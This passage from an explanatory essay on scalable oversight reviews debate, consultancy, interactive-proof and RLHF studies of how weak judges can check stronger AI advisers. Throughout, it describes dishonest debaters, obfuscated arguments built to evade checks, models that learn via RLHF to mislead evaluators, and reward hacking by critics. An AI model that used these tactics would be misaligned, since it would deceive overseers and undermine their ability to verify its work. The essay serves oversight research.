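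The experiment could still have missed a useful benefit. With about 238 verdicts per protocol, the difference between the two kinds of debate has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is approximate because the same judges and questions recur. An improvement in accuracy from 88% to 94% would halve wrong verdicts, and the data only just rule it out. Adding 2,362 verdicts from seven pilot experiments gave similar results, but only two of the pilots let judges ask questions.

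The comparison between the two consultancies measures something different, because the static version also contained questions. GPT-4-Turbo asked them, and the human judge read the transcript. This is close to a yoked control, but the questioner was an AI rather than another judge, and the software generated a new transcript for every judge, so the live and static groups didn't see the same content. The experiment also had no consultancy without questions, so it can't show whether questioning a lone adviser is better than reading the adviser's statement.

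Judges may have done better with a consultant when they asked their own questions. The evidence that debate beat consultancy was stronger when judges only read (p = 0.001) than when they asked questions (p = 0.048), although debate was equally accurate in both conditions. If the researchers used a standard test on groups of equal size, these p-values correspond to consultancy judges being right about 76% of the time when they only read and 81% when they asked questions. That five-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report no significant difference.

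Adding judges improved accuracy more than adding questions from the judge. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people who had judged the same question, with more weight given to confident verdicts, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different transcript, so pooling also brought in new arguments. Pooling verdicts on a single transcript may help less.

### What went wrong in the failed cases

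Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts and compared them with the stories. A verdict could have several causes, and the figures combine static and interactive versions.

| Cause | Failed consultancies | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 74% | |
| Judge went along with a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | |
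| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |
| Honest adviser chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not properly answer the opponent | | 26% |
| Honest adviser did not address the judge's question | 3% | 5% |

In the failed consultancies, judges often asked for evidence against the consultant's answer and received none. An honest consultant has no such evidence and a dishonest one withholds it, so the judge learns very little from not receiving any.

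In the failed debates, the honest debater often left out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. The judge's questions can't do much about that, because a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know which passage to ask for. But she can notice when a debater has ignored an argument and ask him to answer it. This might have helped in the quarter of failed debates where the honest debater did not properly answer the other side.

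### Questions and rounds with AI judges

Khan and colleagues ran larger tests with AI judges. The tests used models from 2023, so they are evidence of how an exchange can help or mislead, but not of how accurate people would be with today's advisers. The AI judges also differed from the human judges in being overconfident rather than underconfident, favouring longer arguments, and sometimes believing quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

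In a test on 400 questions, letting GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters lowered the accuracy of AI judges. Accuracy did not change in the test with human judges, so neither test provided evidence that questions improve a debate.

The researchers also varied the number of rounds from one to six. In debate, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, but weaker judges became clearly less accurate. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the dishonest debater grows more persuasive over time. But when GPT-4-Turbo scored individual arguments, it rated those for the wrong answer less convincing in later rounds. The weaker judges may instead have lost track of the longer text.

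In consultancy, accuracy rose with more rounds. Judges became less willing to accept the consultant's answer whether it was true or false, but acceptance fell more for false answers (f) than for true ones (t). This is the reverse of the probing effect in interviews. The researchers suspect that the AI judge became less inclined to defer to the consultant as it asked more questions. Each extra round added both a question and a reply, so the test can't separate their effects.

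In a survey during the pilots, 44% of the 16 human judges who responded said that more than three rounds would be useful, and none said that they usually decided after the first. The human experiment always used three rounds, so it doesn't show whether more would have helped.

### More persuasive advisers

An adviser who can reply chooses what to say next, and a more skilled adviser will choose better replies. To imitate this, Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument. A second model, which had not seen the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge, whether or not it was true.

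Generating several versions of each argument made AI judges more accurate in debate. Debaters became better at defending either answer, but they improved more when their answer was right. In consultancy, the same method made judges less accurate because consultants improved more when their answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the models already arguing well for true answers and poorly for false ones, which left the false side more room to improve. With 16 versions per argument, GPT-4-Turbo judges were right 76% of the time in debate and 54% in consultancy.

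A smaller test with people fits the result for debate. Human judges were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, which AI judges had rated as more persuasive. The weaker responses may also have come from difficulty finding the right passage, so persuasiveness need not be the cause. AI judges rated Claude 2.1 as much more persuasive than GPT-3.5, but human judges did about equally well with both, so AI judges' ratings are an imperfect guide to what convinces people.

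Choosing the best of 32 arguments also puts only mild pressure on a model to win. A model trained to win over many debates could discover misleading tactics that never appear in 32 attempts. The models in this experiment also tended to concede when they had to defend a false answer, and the researchers had to rewrite the models' instructions repeatedly to prevent it. If models lose that reluctance, making them more persuasive may no longer help judges find the truth.

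### When one objection is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether the later rounds of a debate are needed. A strong AI answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A copy of that AI, acting as critic, read each answer and argued that it was right or wrong. The judge was a weaker AI that could see the problem and the answer, unlike judges in debates about a story they can't read.

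For three of five model pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 compared with hearing only the AI that wrote the answer. (The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.) The truth advantage grew because the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while their acceptance of right ones barely changed.

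In the experiments reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), almost all of the debate's effect on verdicts came from the critic's first message. Judges who read only that message and the original answer reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The researchers also let the judge ask questions in a preliminary test with one pair of models, but left this out because it made no significant difference to accuracy.

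One example shows why a single message can be enough. An AI had to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram, with n points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number s. The program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the root. The whole tree then counts n, and each of the n − 1 remaining points counts 1. With three points the minimum is 5, so a sum of 3 is impossible, but the program did not reject it.

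On its own, the judge re-ran the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program failed. The judge could then work out the minimum for itself, trace the input through the program and reject the answer without needing further argument.

The critic didn't help with the other two pairs of models. In one case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result for n = 0, but the judge approved the program after writing a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't have. With that pair of models, judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves 82% of the time without a critic, but only 31% of the time in full debates. They had begun to summarise the critic's claims instead of testing them. With both pairs, the critic was also hardly better than the judge at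 telling right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the critic's weakness or the judge's failure to check mattered more.

The result comes from only five pairs of models, and the size of the benefit depended on the wording of the instructions. For one pair, the benefit fell from 14 points to about 7 when the judge received simpler instructions. Elasky and colleagues add that later rounds may still be useful for training models, which they did not test. The result is evidence that the exchange can stop early, but it doesn't show that advisers can ignore each other, because the critic had read the answer before writing its first message.

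### Experts who may change their minds

In a debate, neither side is allowed to concede, so the judge always has to settle the dispute. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI experts try to settle it themselves. The two models first answer an expert-level exam question separately. If they disagree, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step where their arguments diverge. After each exchange, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker AI judge then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

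The judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. In the paper's theoretical model, one of the two starting answers is always right, so a judge who picked one at random would be right half the time.

A simplified version of that model shows when the method should help. Let c be the share of disputes in which the experts end up agreeing on the right answer, and d the share in which they still disagree. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. If she always accepts an agreed answer, then

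accuracy = c + d·q.

In a debate the experts always disagree, so accuracy equals q. Suppose instead that the experts can settle disputes, and that out of 100 they settle 45 correctly and 15 wrongly, and leave 40 open. A judge who can only guess (q = 0.5) would get 45 + 20 = 65 right, compared with 50 in a debate. A judge who picks the right side 80% of the time (q = 0.8) would get 45 + 32 = 77 right, compared with 80 in a debate. If q is the same for open and settled disputes, letting the experts settle disputes helps only when they do so correctly more often than the judge would have.

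This depends on the experts trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that they do, and say that debate and their collaborative method are similarly vulnerable if a model is dishonest. The collaborative method seems riskier to me in one respect, because if a dishonest expert persuades an honest one, the judge hears two experts agree and nobody object.

 

The 13-point gap doesn't show that interaction itself helped, because debaters also respond to each other. Showing that would require a comparison with two statements written independently. One test by Khan and colleagues comes close to this. Their debaters wrote the first round without seeing each other's arguments, so a one-round debate was two independent statements. AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, which suggests that the debaters' replies to each other added little.

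### Why questions added so little

Judges may have asked poor questions. This would fit most failed consultancies, in which the judge asked questions but didn't get the evidence she needed. Students in tutoring sessions also rarely ask questions that uncover a problem. But poor questions can't explain why extra rounds of questioning helped AI judges in consultancy.

An opponent may already raise most of what a judge would think to ask. This would explain why extra rounds helped judges with one adviser but not judges with two, and why the critic's first message helped almost as much as a whole debate. But opponents were far from perfect, and in two thirds of the failed debates the honest side had chosen poor quotations.

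The verified quotations may also account for much of the judges' accuracy. A judge who can see genuine evidence from both sides has less need to ask for more. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read versions with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free argument made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead them. Among the surveyed human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

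The opponent and the verified quotations together seem to explain the human result best, although the evidence is incomplete. The consultancies had no opponent, but they always included questions from either the judge or GPT-4-Turbo. Advisers could use verified quotations in all four protocols. If the quotations matter most, the result may not apply to subjects where nobody can verify what the advisers cite. Questioners would have more to uncover there, but a dishonest adviser could invent an answer to each question.

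## Repeated checks: what interactive proofs promise and people can deliver

Judges' questions added little in the debates about hidden stories, but theoretical computer science gives a strong reason to expect questions to help. In an *interactive proof*, a judge with little computing power questions an adviser who has unlimited power and may be lying. If she asks the right questions, she still reaches the right verdict almost every time.

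### Telling Coke from Pepsi

Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, explain interactive proofs with a taste test. Marla tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, he randomly puts one drink in the left cup and the other in the right. She tastes both and says which is which. If she can't tell them apart, she still has a 50% chance of being right, so they repeat the test 50 times. Her chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 2^50, about one in a quadrillion.

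Arthur doesn't have to taste any difference himself or understand how Marla does it, but he must be unpredictable. If he swapped the cups each time, she could notice the pattern and pass without tasting anything.

Arora and Barak prove a general version of this point. If the adviser can predict every question, interaction adds nothing, because he could write the whole conversation in advance and the judge could check the transcript alone. Goldreich makes the same point in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*: "No point to interact with a predictable person who is computationally weaker." The result assumes a judge who never misunderstands what she reads, so it doesn't contradict the tutoring experiments, where dialogue helped students who couldn't follow the text.

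In the formal definition of an interactive proof, the judge must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 when the adviser is honest, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the adviser does. Repeating the whole procedure and taking the majority verdict pushes both error rates towards zero.

The taste test has a close mathematical counterpart, which uses two networks of numbered points joined by lines. To prove that the networks have the same structure, an adviser can write down which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. To prove that they differ, he can take a test in which the judge secretly picks one network, shuffles its numbers and asks him which one she started with. He can always tell if the networks differ, but if they have the same structure, the shuffled copy contains no clue and he is right half the time. When Arora and Barak wrote, nobody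 knew of a short written proof that would work for every pair of different networks.

Adi Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that the yes-or-no problems with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). Most researchers believe this set is much larger than NP, the set of problems with short written proofs. For example, a map coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match is a short proof that three colours are enough. If three colours are not enough, there may be no short written proof of that, but an adviser can still prove it interactively.

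### Why debate adds a second adviser

Shamir's theorem doesn't directly help someone who oversees an AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical interactive proofs need a problem in exact mathematical form. Whether a passage in a contract is acceptable, for example, depends on human judgement, which nobody can write out as a formula.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) avoid this problem by adding a second adviser who argues against the first. The two narrow their disagreement to one small question, which is all the judge has to answer.

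Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest adviser says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. He must also give a count for each half of the range, and for the two counts to add up to 26, at least one must be false. He might correctly say 15 for the numbers up to 50 and then 11 for the rest, when there are 10. His opponent challenges the second count, and the adviser must split that half in the same way. After about seven splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the primes up to a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough.

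Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE. If a single adviser instead gives her an answer and a supporting argument, she can settle only problems in NP. They call these results analogies, since real AI systems don't play perfectly and human judges aren't algorithms.

Debate also helped a judge more when the dishonest debater had to commit to a claim. In a small experiment, two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and a third judged after seeing only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its digit in advance and so could change its claim when challenged.

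### When the judge makes mistakes

A human judge can misread a record or lose her place. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends the theory to a person who questions a single AI and sometimes makes mistakes.

Its main example is an organiser who reviews a conference schedule that the AI claims has no conflicts. Before talking to the AI, she lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round she draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails.

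The protection against false claims depends on two numbers:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries out the check correctly.

In the worst case, every check she gets wrong passes. The chance that a false claim passes a check is therefore at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She chooses the risk δ of accepting a false claim that she can tolerate, and accepts when the score reaches 1/δ. She can do at most T rounds. The first theorem states that, for every false claim and every strategy the AI might use,

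probability that the score reaches 1/δ within T rounds ≤ δ.

The second theorem concerns true claims and an honest AI. Let a be the lowest chance that the AI gives an adequate answer, and suppose K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the T rounds. The organiser then accepts a true claim with probability at least (a·c)^K. If the rates differ between rounds, the bound is the product of the K rounds' values of a·c.

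Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, but q and c must hold however the conversation has gone, even if the AI has done its best to confuse her. A success rate averaged over many people or many checks doesn't meet this condition. The paper reports no tests with people, so nobody yet knows what values of c are realistic.

Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them. Otherwise, the number of checks can be impractical even with favourable values. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks only one. A random check then misses the conflict 99% of the time. If the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly and tolerates a 5% risk of accepting a bad schedule, she needs 332 checks in a row without finding a conflict. With that many checks, she could go through the entire list three times.

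Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In an example with assumed error rates, a person must verify the product of two large tables of numbers. If she does the full multiplication, she has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake, which is above a 5% limit on false acceptance. Five small randomised checks reduce that risk to 3.3%, and she still accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. The advantage disappears if the full multiplication is a little easier than the example assumes.

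### Ten checks

Requiring more passes makes a judge less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. In a made-up example, the judge does ten independent checks. A true claim passes each check with probability 0.9, because the judge or an honest adviser sometimes makes a mistake, and a false claim passes each with probability 0.6.

| Passes required | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
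|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 35% | 0.6% | 67% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 5% | 84% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 17% | 88% |
| 7 of 10 | 99% | 38% | 80% |
| A single check | 90% | 60% | 65% |

A judge who accepts only claims that pass all ten checks rejects almost every false claim but also about two thirds of the true ones, so balanced accuracy is hardly better than with a single check. Accepting claims that pass at least eight of the ten raises balanced accuracy to 88%.

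The organiser's rule of rejecting at the first failure therefore rejects many true claims when honest mistakes are common. With these rates and a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, she would accept after six straight passes, which lets through 4.7% of false claims and 53% of true ones. Requiring nine passes out of ten lets through about the same share of false claims but 74% of true ones.

### One framing can pass every check

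These figures depend on each check giving the judge a new chance to catch the error. Suppose a speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. The AI tells the organiser that short overlaps don't matter, because speakers can slip out early. If she believes this, she will excuse Lee's conflict and every similar one she draws afterwards. Ten passes then show little more than that she accepted one bad argument.

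Suppose the misleading argument convinces half of all judges. Those judges pass a false claim on 95% of checks, and the others pass it on 25%. The average is still 60%, as in the table, but the results are very different:

| Rule | False claims accepted, independent checks | False claims accepted, shared framing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 passes in a row | 5% | 37% |
| 8 of 10 | 17% | 49% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.6% | 30% |

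More checks don't solve the problem. If the judge does 100 checks and requires 80 passes, she accepts almost no false claims when her errors are independent, but she still accepts half of them when the errors come from a shared framing. Once convinced, she passes false claims more often than true ones (95% against 90%), so no pass mark would separate true claims from false ones.

The theorem is still correct, but this case doesn't meet its condition. After several passes, the judge has probably accepted the framing, and the chance that a false claim passes the next check is close to 95%. An overseer who measured an average of 60% and used it as the bound would wrongly think she was safe. The framing could also come from the judge herself. Irving and colleagues worry that people may judge arguments by what they already believe, and a false belief of this kind would affect every check in the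 same way.

An AI can also coordinate its own answers by fitting each one to what it has already said. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this by saving the AI's state and restoring it before each new question. The AI then can't know what else the judge has asked, unless it has kept notes outside the saved state. But nobody can restore the judge this way. If she has accepted a misleading definition, she will apply it to every restored copy's answers, so a second person who hasn't heard the definition would have to do some of the checks.

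### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the debate about prime numbers, the opponent always knew which half of the range to attack, but in the physics debates at OpenAI, opponents often couldn't tell. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano) calls the arguments that caused this problem *obfuscated arguments*.

A dishonest debater might say that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. To defend his answer, the debater can pick some number X and make two claims, that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. His opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but might have to find a factor to say which, and that can be too hard for both of them. If the argument is split in two ten times and the opponent has to guess which half to attack each time, he will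 reach a single hidden flaw in about one in a thousand debates.

The judge can't distrust every argument whose critic fails to find a mistake, because a dishonest critic can claim that a long but correct proof surely has an error somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, nearly every step the judge inspects is right. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a false argument passes a random check 99.9% of the time, compared with 60% in the ten-check example.

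A judge might learn to be suspicious of the argument about factors, because factoring is famously hard. Barnes and Christiano admit this, but they could build obfuscated arguments without such an obvious warning sign for all the physics questions they were studying. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the answer look well supported.

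Honest arguments in these debates were also long. The researchers wrote out two of them and had 20 to 30 steps before either was half finished. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. An expert may know the answer from experience and still be unable to give a layperson a short proof. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support a long argument only if random checking would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because the conclusion would be wrong only if there were many flaws.

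### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. Their protocol works as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The other AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two then repeat the process with that subclaim.
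4. At the last level, a human judgement settles the question.

The prover gains points if the estimate was wrong in the direction it named and loses points if the error was in the other direction. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time. That averages to zero, so the prover can't expect to profit from a flaw that neither AI can find.

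By the main theorem, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim that might come up and its argument is *stable*. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can always keep the prover's average score low, even when the argument is obfuscated. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the bound on how much more grows steeply with the number of subclaims in each split. The bound includes a factor of 64 for splits into two and 32,768 for splits into five, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

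Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A 1% chance of error in each study can create at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail, if exactly one step is always wrong. (The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a version from July 2026 corrects the theorem.)

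An estimator can therefore defeat a true but delicate argument by doubting each part a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. The approach rejects some true claims in order to keep out false ones, so it restricts what an AI can prove more than it solves the problem that Barnes and Christiano found. For instance, a programmer AI could no longer rely on one long chain of reasoning about its code. It would have to supply many tests, so that doubt about any one of them wouldn't defeat its case.

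Chen and colleagues do without a second adviser, but they need a similar condition, which is that the result must stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If a false result would need errors in more than 5% of those judgements, 60 random checks would find at least one error more than 95% of the time. Guan and colleagues ran an experiment with an image classifier in place of the human. Checking calculations that used up to 67 million of the classifier's judgements took a median of about 76 of them. Both papers treat each human judgement as correct by definition, so a judge who makes mistakes would weaken the guarantee.

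### When a question counts as a check

In the conference example, the organiser may ask the AI to explain an entry, and the answer may show her where to look next. But her evidence score stays the same, because an AI defending a false claim could explain the entry just as smoothly. A question counts as a check only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the adviser replies. The judge also has to decide on the exact claim and the standard for passing before she hears the reply.

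Most questions in the consultancy experiments did not meet this standard, because a dishonest consultant could withhold the evidence. Hartwig's trained interrogators came closer by hiding facts from the suspects they questioned.

Simulations in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* suggest that questioning can be unreliable without such checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers and chose its own questions. On graduate-level science questions, it accepted unchanged 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted unchanged 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. This last difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that questioning still favoured right answers on the harder exam.

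A judge can question the adviser freely and still get a guarantee if she chooses at random, in each round, whether to run a random check or follow up on something the adviser said. In the ten-check example, a false claim fails a check 40% of the time. If she runs checks in about half the rounds and assumes that her other questions catch nothing, she needs 14 straight rounds without a failed check, instead of six, to keep the risk below 5%.

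Some checks don't need a live adviser. The organiser could compare the schedule with the records herself, and the paper leaves open whether dialogue adds anything once she has the same evidence. The taste test does need a live adviser, because Marla can't write down her answers before Arthur has arranged the cups.

An overseer could use the same kind of test on an AI that says only one of two versions of a program has a security flaw. She could rename the variables, show a fresh copy of the AI one version at random, and ask whether it has the flaw. If the AI does no better than chance over many rounds, she has good reason to doubt its report. If it is right every time, she knows it can tell the two versions apart, but she still has to find out whether the difference is a security flaw.

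## Designing live oversight of AI more capable than the judge

In most of the experiments with human judges, the adviser did not learn from the judges' verdicts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), by contrast, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of what they approved. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so AI developers often train a second AI to imitate them, or have an AI do the rating itself (RLAIF). An overseer's habits of judgement therefore shape the adviser she faces after the next round of training.

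With p again as the share of answers that are right, a judge approves

approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f.

Training can raise this number by making more answers right or by making wrong answers easier to accept. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from f to t, so the truth advantage is also the adviser's reward for being right. In the COVID-19 consultancies the truth advantage was 21 points, so an adviser trained on those verdicts would gain 21 points of approval for each wrong answer it corrected. It could gain just as much by learning to argue for wrong answers as convincingly as for right ones.

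A large gap in ability makes this harder to notice. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways, so a judge can't rely on her sense of which mistakes are likely.

### What training on approval does to judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on people. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and paid 45 evaluators to judge the models' output from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

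| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, imitated preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so almost none of the extra approval reflected better answers. Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained models, spending slightly longer on each program and writing slightly more tests. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%, yet the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved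 and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

The models date from 2023 and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems or to judges with more time. The evaluators couldn't ask questions, so the experiment did not test whether a model trained on whole conversations might also learn to answer objections.

### Whether an opponent relieves the pressure

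Jiang and colleagues note that debaters still gain by convincing the judge, which may not coincide with finding the truth. But if one debater misleads the judge, the other gains by exposing it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task the reward is supposed to measure. The researchers trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker AI judge that its solutions were right. In one version the model argued alone, and in another a copy of it criticised each solution and earned whatever share of the reward the model lost.

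When the model argued alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model had picked up habits that won approval but had nothing to do with mathematics, such as an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain of about two points is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

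The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections until it won on almost every problem, and the researchers had to limit its objections to between 50 and 150 words. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on defeating them, and by the end it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them.

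Another team, working with smaller models and easier problems, saw judges make the opposite error. The solutions improved during training, but the critic learned to condemn everything harshly, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct answers. An overseer who watched only for false acceptances would have missed this.

A remake of the old game about handwritten digits suggests why an opponent helps. A weak image classifier saw four of an image's 36 squares, and the researchers controlled how thoroughly the adviser searched for squares that would lead it to the adviser's answer. As the search became more thorough, accuracy with a single adviser fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the images. When an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy stayed roughly level. Yet debate hardly did better than averaging the classifier's classifications over randomly chosen squares. Its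 lead over a single adviser also disappeared once the researchers trained the classifier on the squares that advisers chose.

The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the adviser from exploiting the judge's blind spots. Nobody can retrain a human judge as thoroughly as a classifier, so she is probably closer to the untrained classifier. The game also gives her a reason to look at some randomly drawn evidence, which the adviser can't select to suit her weaknesses.

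Carro and colleagues summarise a related argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that a dishonest debater can build his case on an error the judge makes consistently, but can't plan around random errors. A panel of judges may offer some protection if its members have different weaknesses.

None of the 2026 training experiments used human judges. They are good evidence that pressure on a judge grows with training, but weaker evidence about how much an opponent would protect a human judge.

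### Before the adviser argues

The judge should write down her answer and her confidence before she hears any argument. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether the adviser corrected a wrong answer or talked her out of a right one.

There is less evidence that writing an answer down first protects the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that *cognitive forcing* (interface features that make people think before they take advice) reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. But participants in the loan and puzzle experiments answered first, and many still abandoned right answers. Recording a first judgement takes almost no effort and is worth doing for the measurement alone.

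### Live questions or written ones

The strongest reason to keep live questions is that some judges, like the physics novices in the tutoring experiments, can't follow a text on their own. Questions also let a judge check the adviser's answers against facts it doesn't know she has, as Hartwig's trained interrogators did, and they give an honest adviser the chance to correct her when she has misread a word.

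Khan and colleagues found no gain from letting human judges question debaters. Free conversation with GPT-4 made people less likely to stick with a correct loan decision. A model trained on many such conversations could learn which replies make judges stop asking questions.

A reasonable compromise is to collect questions in writing and send them together, so the adviser can't use one answer to steer the next question. A colleague can write the questions, and the judge can read the answers and then decide. If their order matters, as it does when the questioner is withholding a fact, the questioner can send two batches. A judge who doesn't understand the claim at all should get a live explanation, preferably from a person or an AI with no stake in the verdict. This advice combines results from different settings, and the experiments covered here did not compare written batches with live questions,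 so an office that adopts it should test it on its own cases.

### What the adviser may send

Limits on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and word limits kept critics from overwhelming an AI judge. These results are strong evidence about persuasion, but neither shows that limits make human judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. An overseer can reduce this problem by keeping the limit but letting the judge request more detail on a particular point.

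She should also require evidence that the judge can check, such as a quotation, a record or a test result. When AI judges could not see the story in question, verified quotations helped them more than free argument did. But evidence helps only if someone has time to check it. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators had the passage in front of them, and the trained model still persuaded them with invented or selectively chosen evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which AI explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

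Dividing the argument among several judges isn't a full solution either. The same paper describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. When Kenton and colleagues made a lone adviser write its solutions in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than without the steps and then fell quickly.

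An adviser trained on approval may also learn which checks people usually make. In a pilot by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and a model trained to pass simple tests did well on tests of that kind. A judge should therefore draw some checks at random from a long list and keep them out of the adviser's training.

### An independent critic

With human judges, adding an opponent is the best-supported design choice. Debate beat consultancy by about ten points in three experiments, although each has weaknesses. The benefit depends on the opponent recognising wrong answers better than the judge does, and on the judge testing the opponent's claims.

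A reader of the work by Elasky and colleagues suggested that a critic from the judge's model family might miss the same errors as the judge, and the team planned to test critics from other families. Until such results are available, using a critic from a different developer is a sensible precaution. When the overseer tests the critic on questions with known answers, she should also count how many correct answers it persuades judges to reject.

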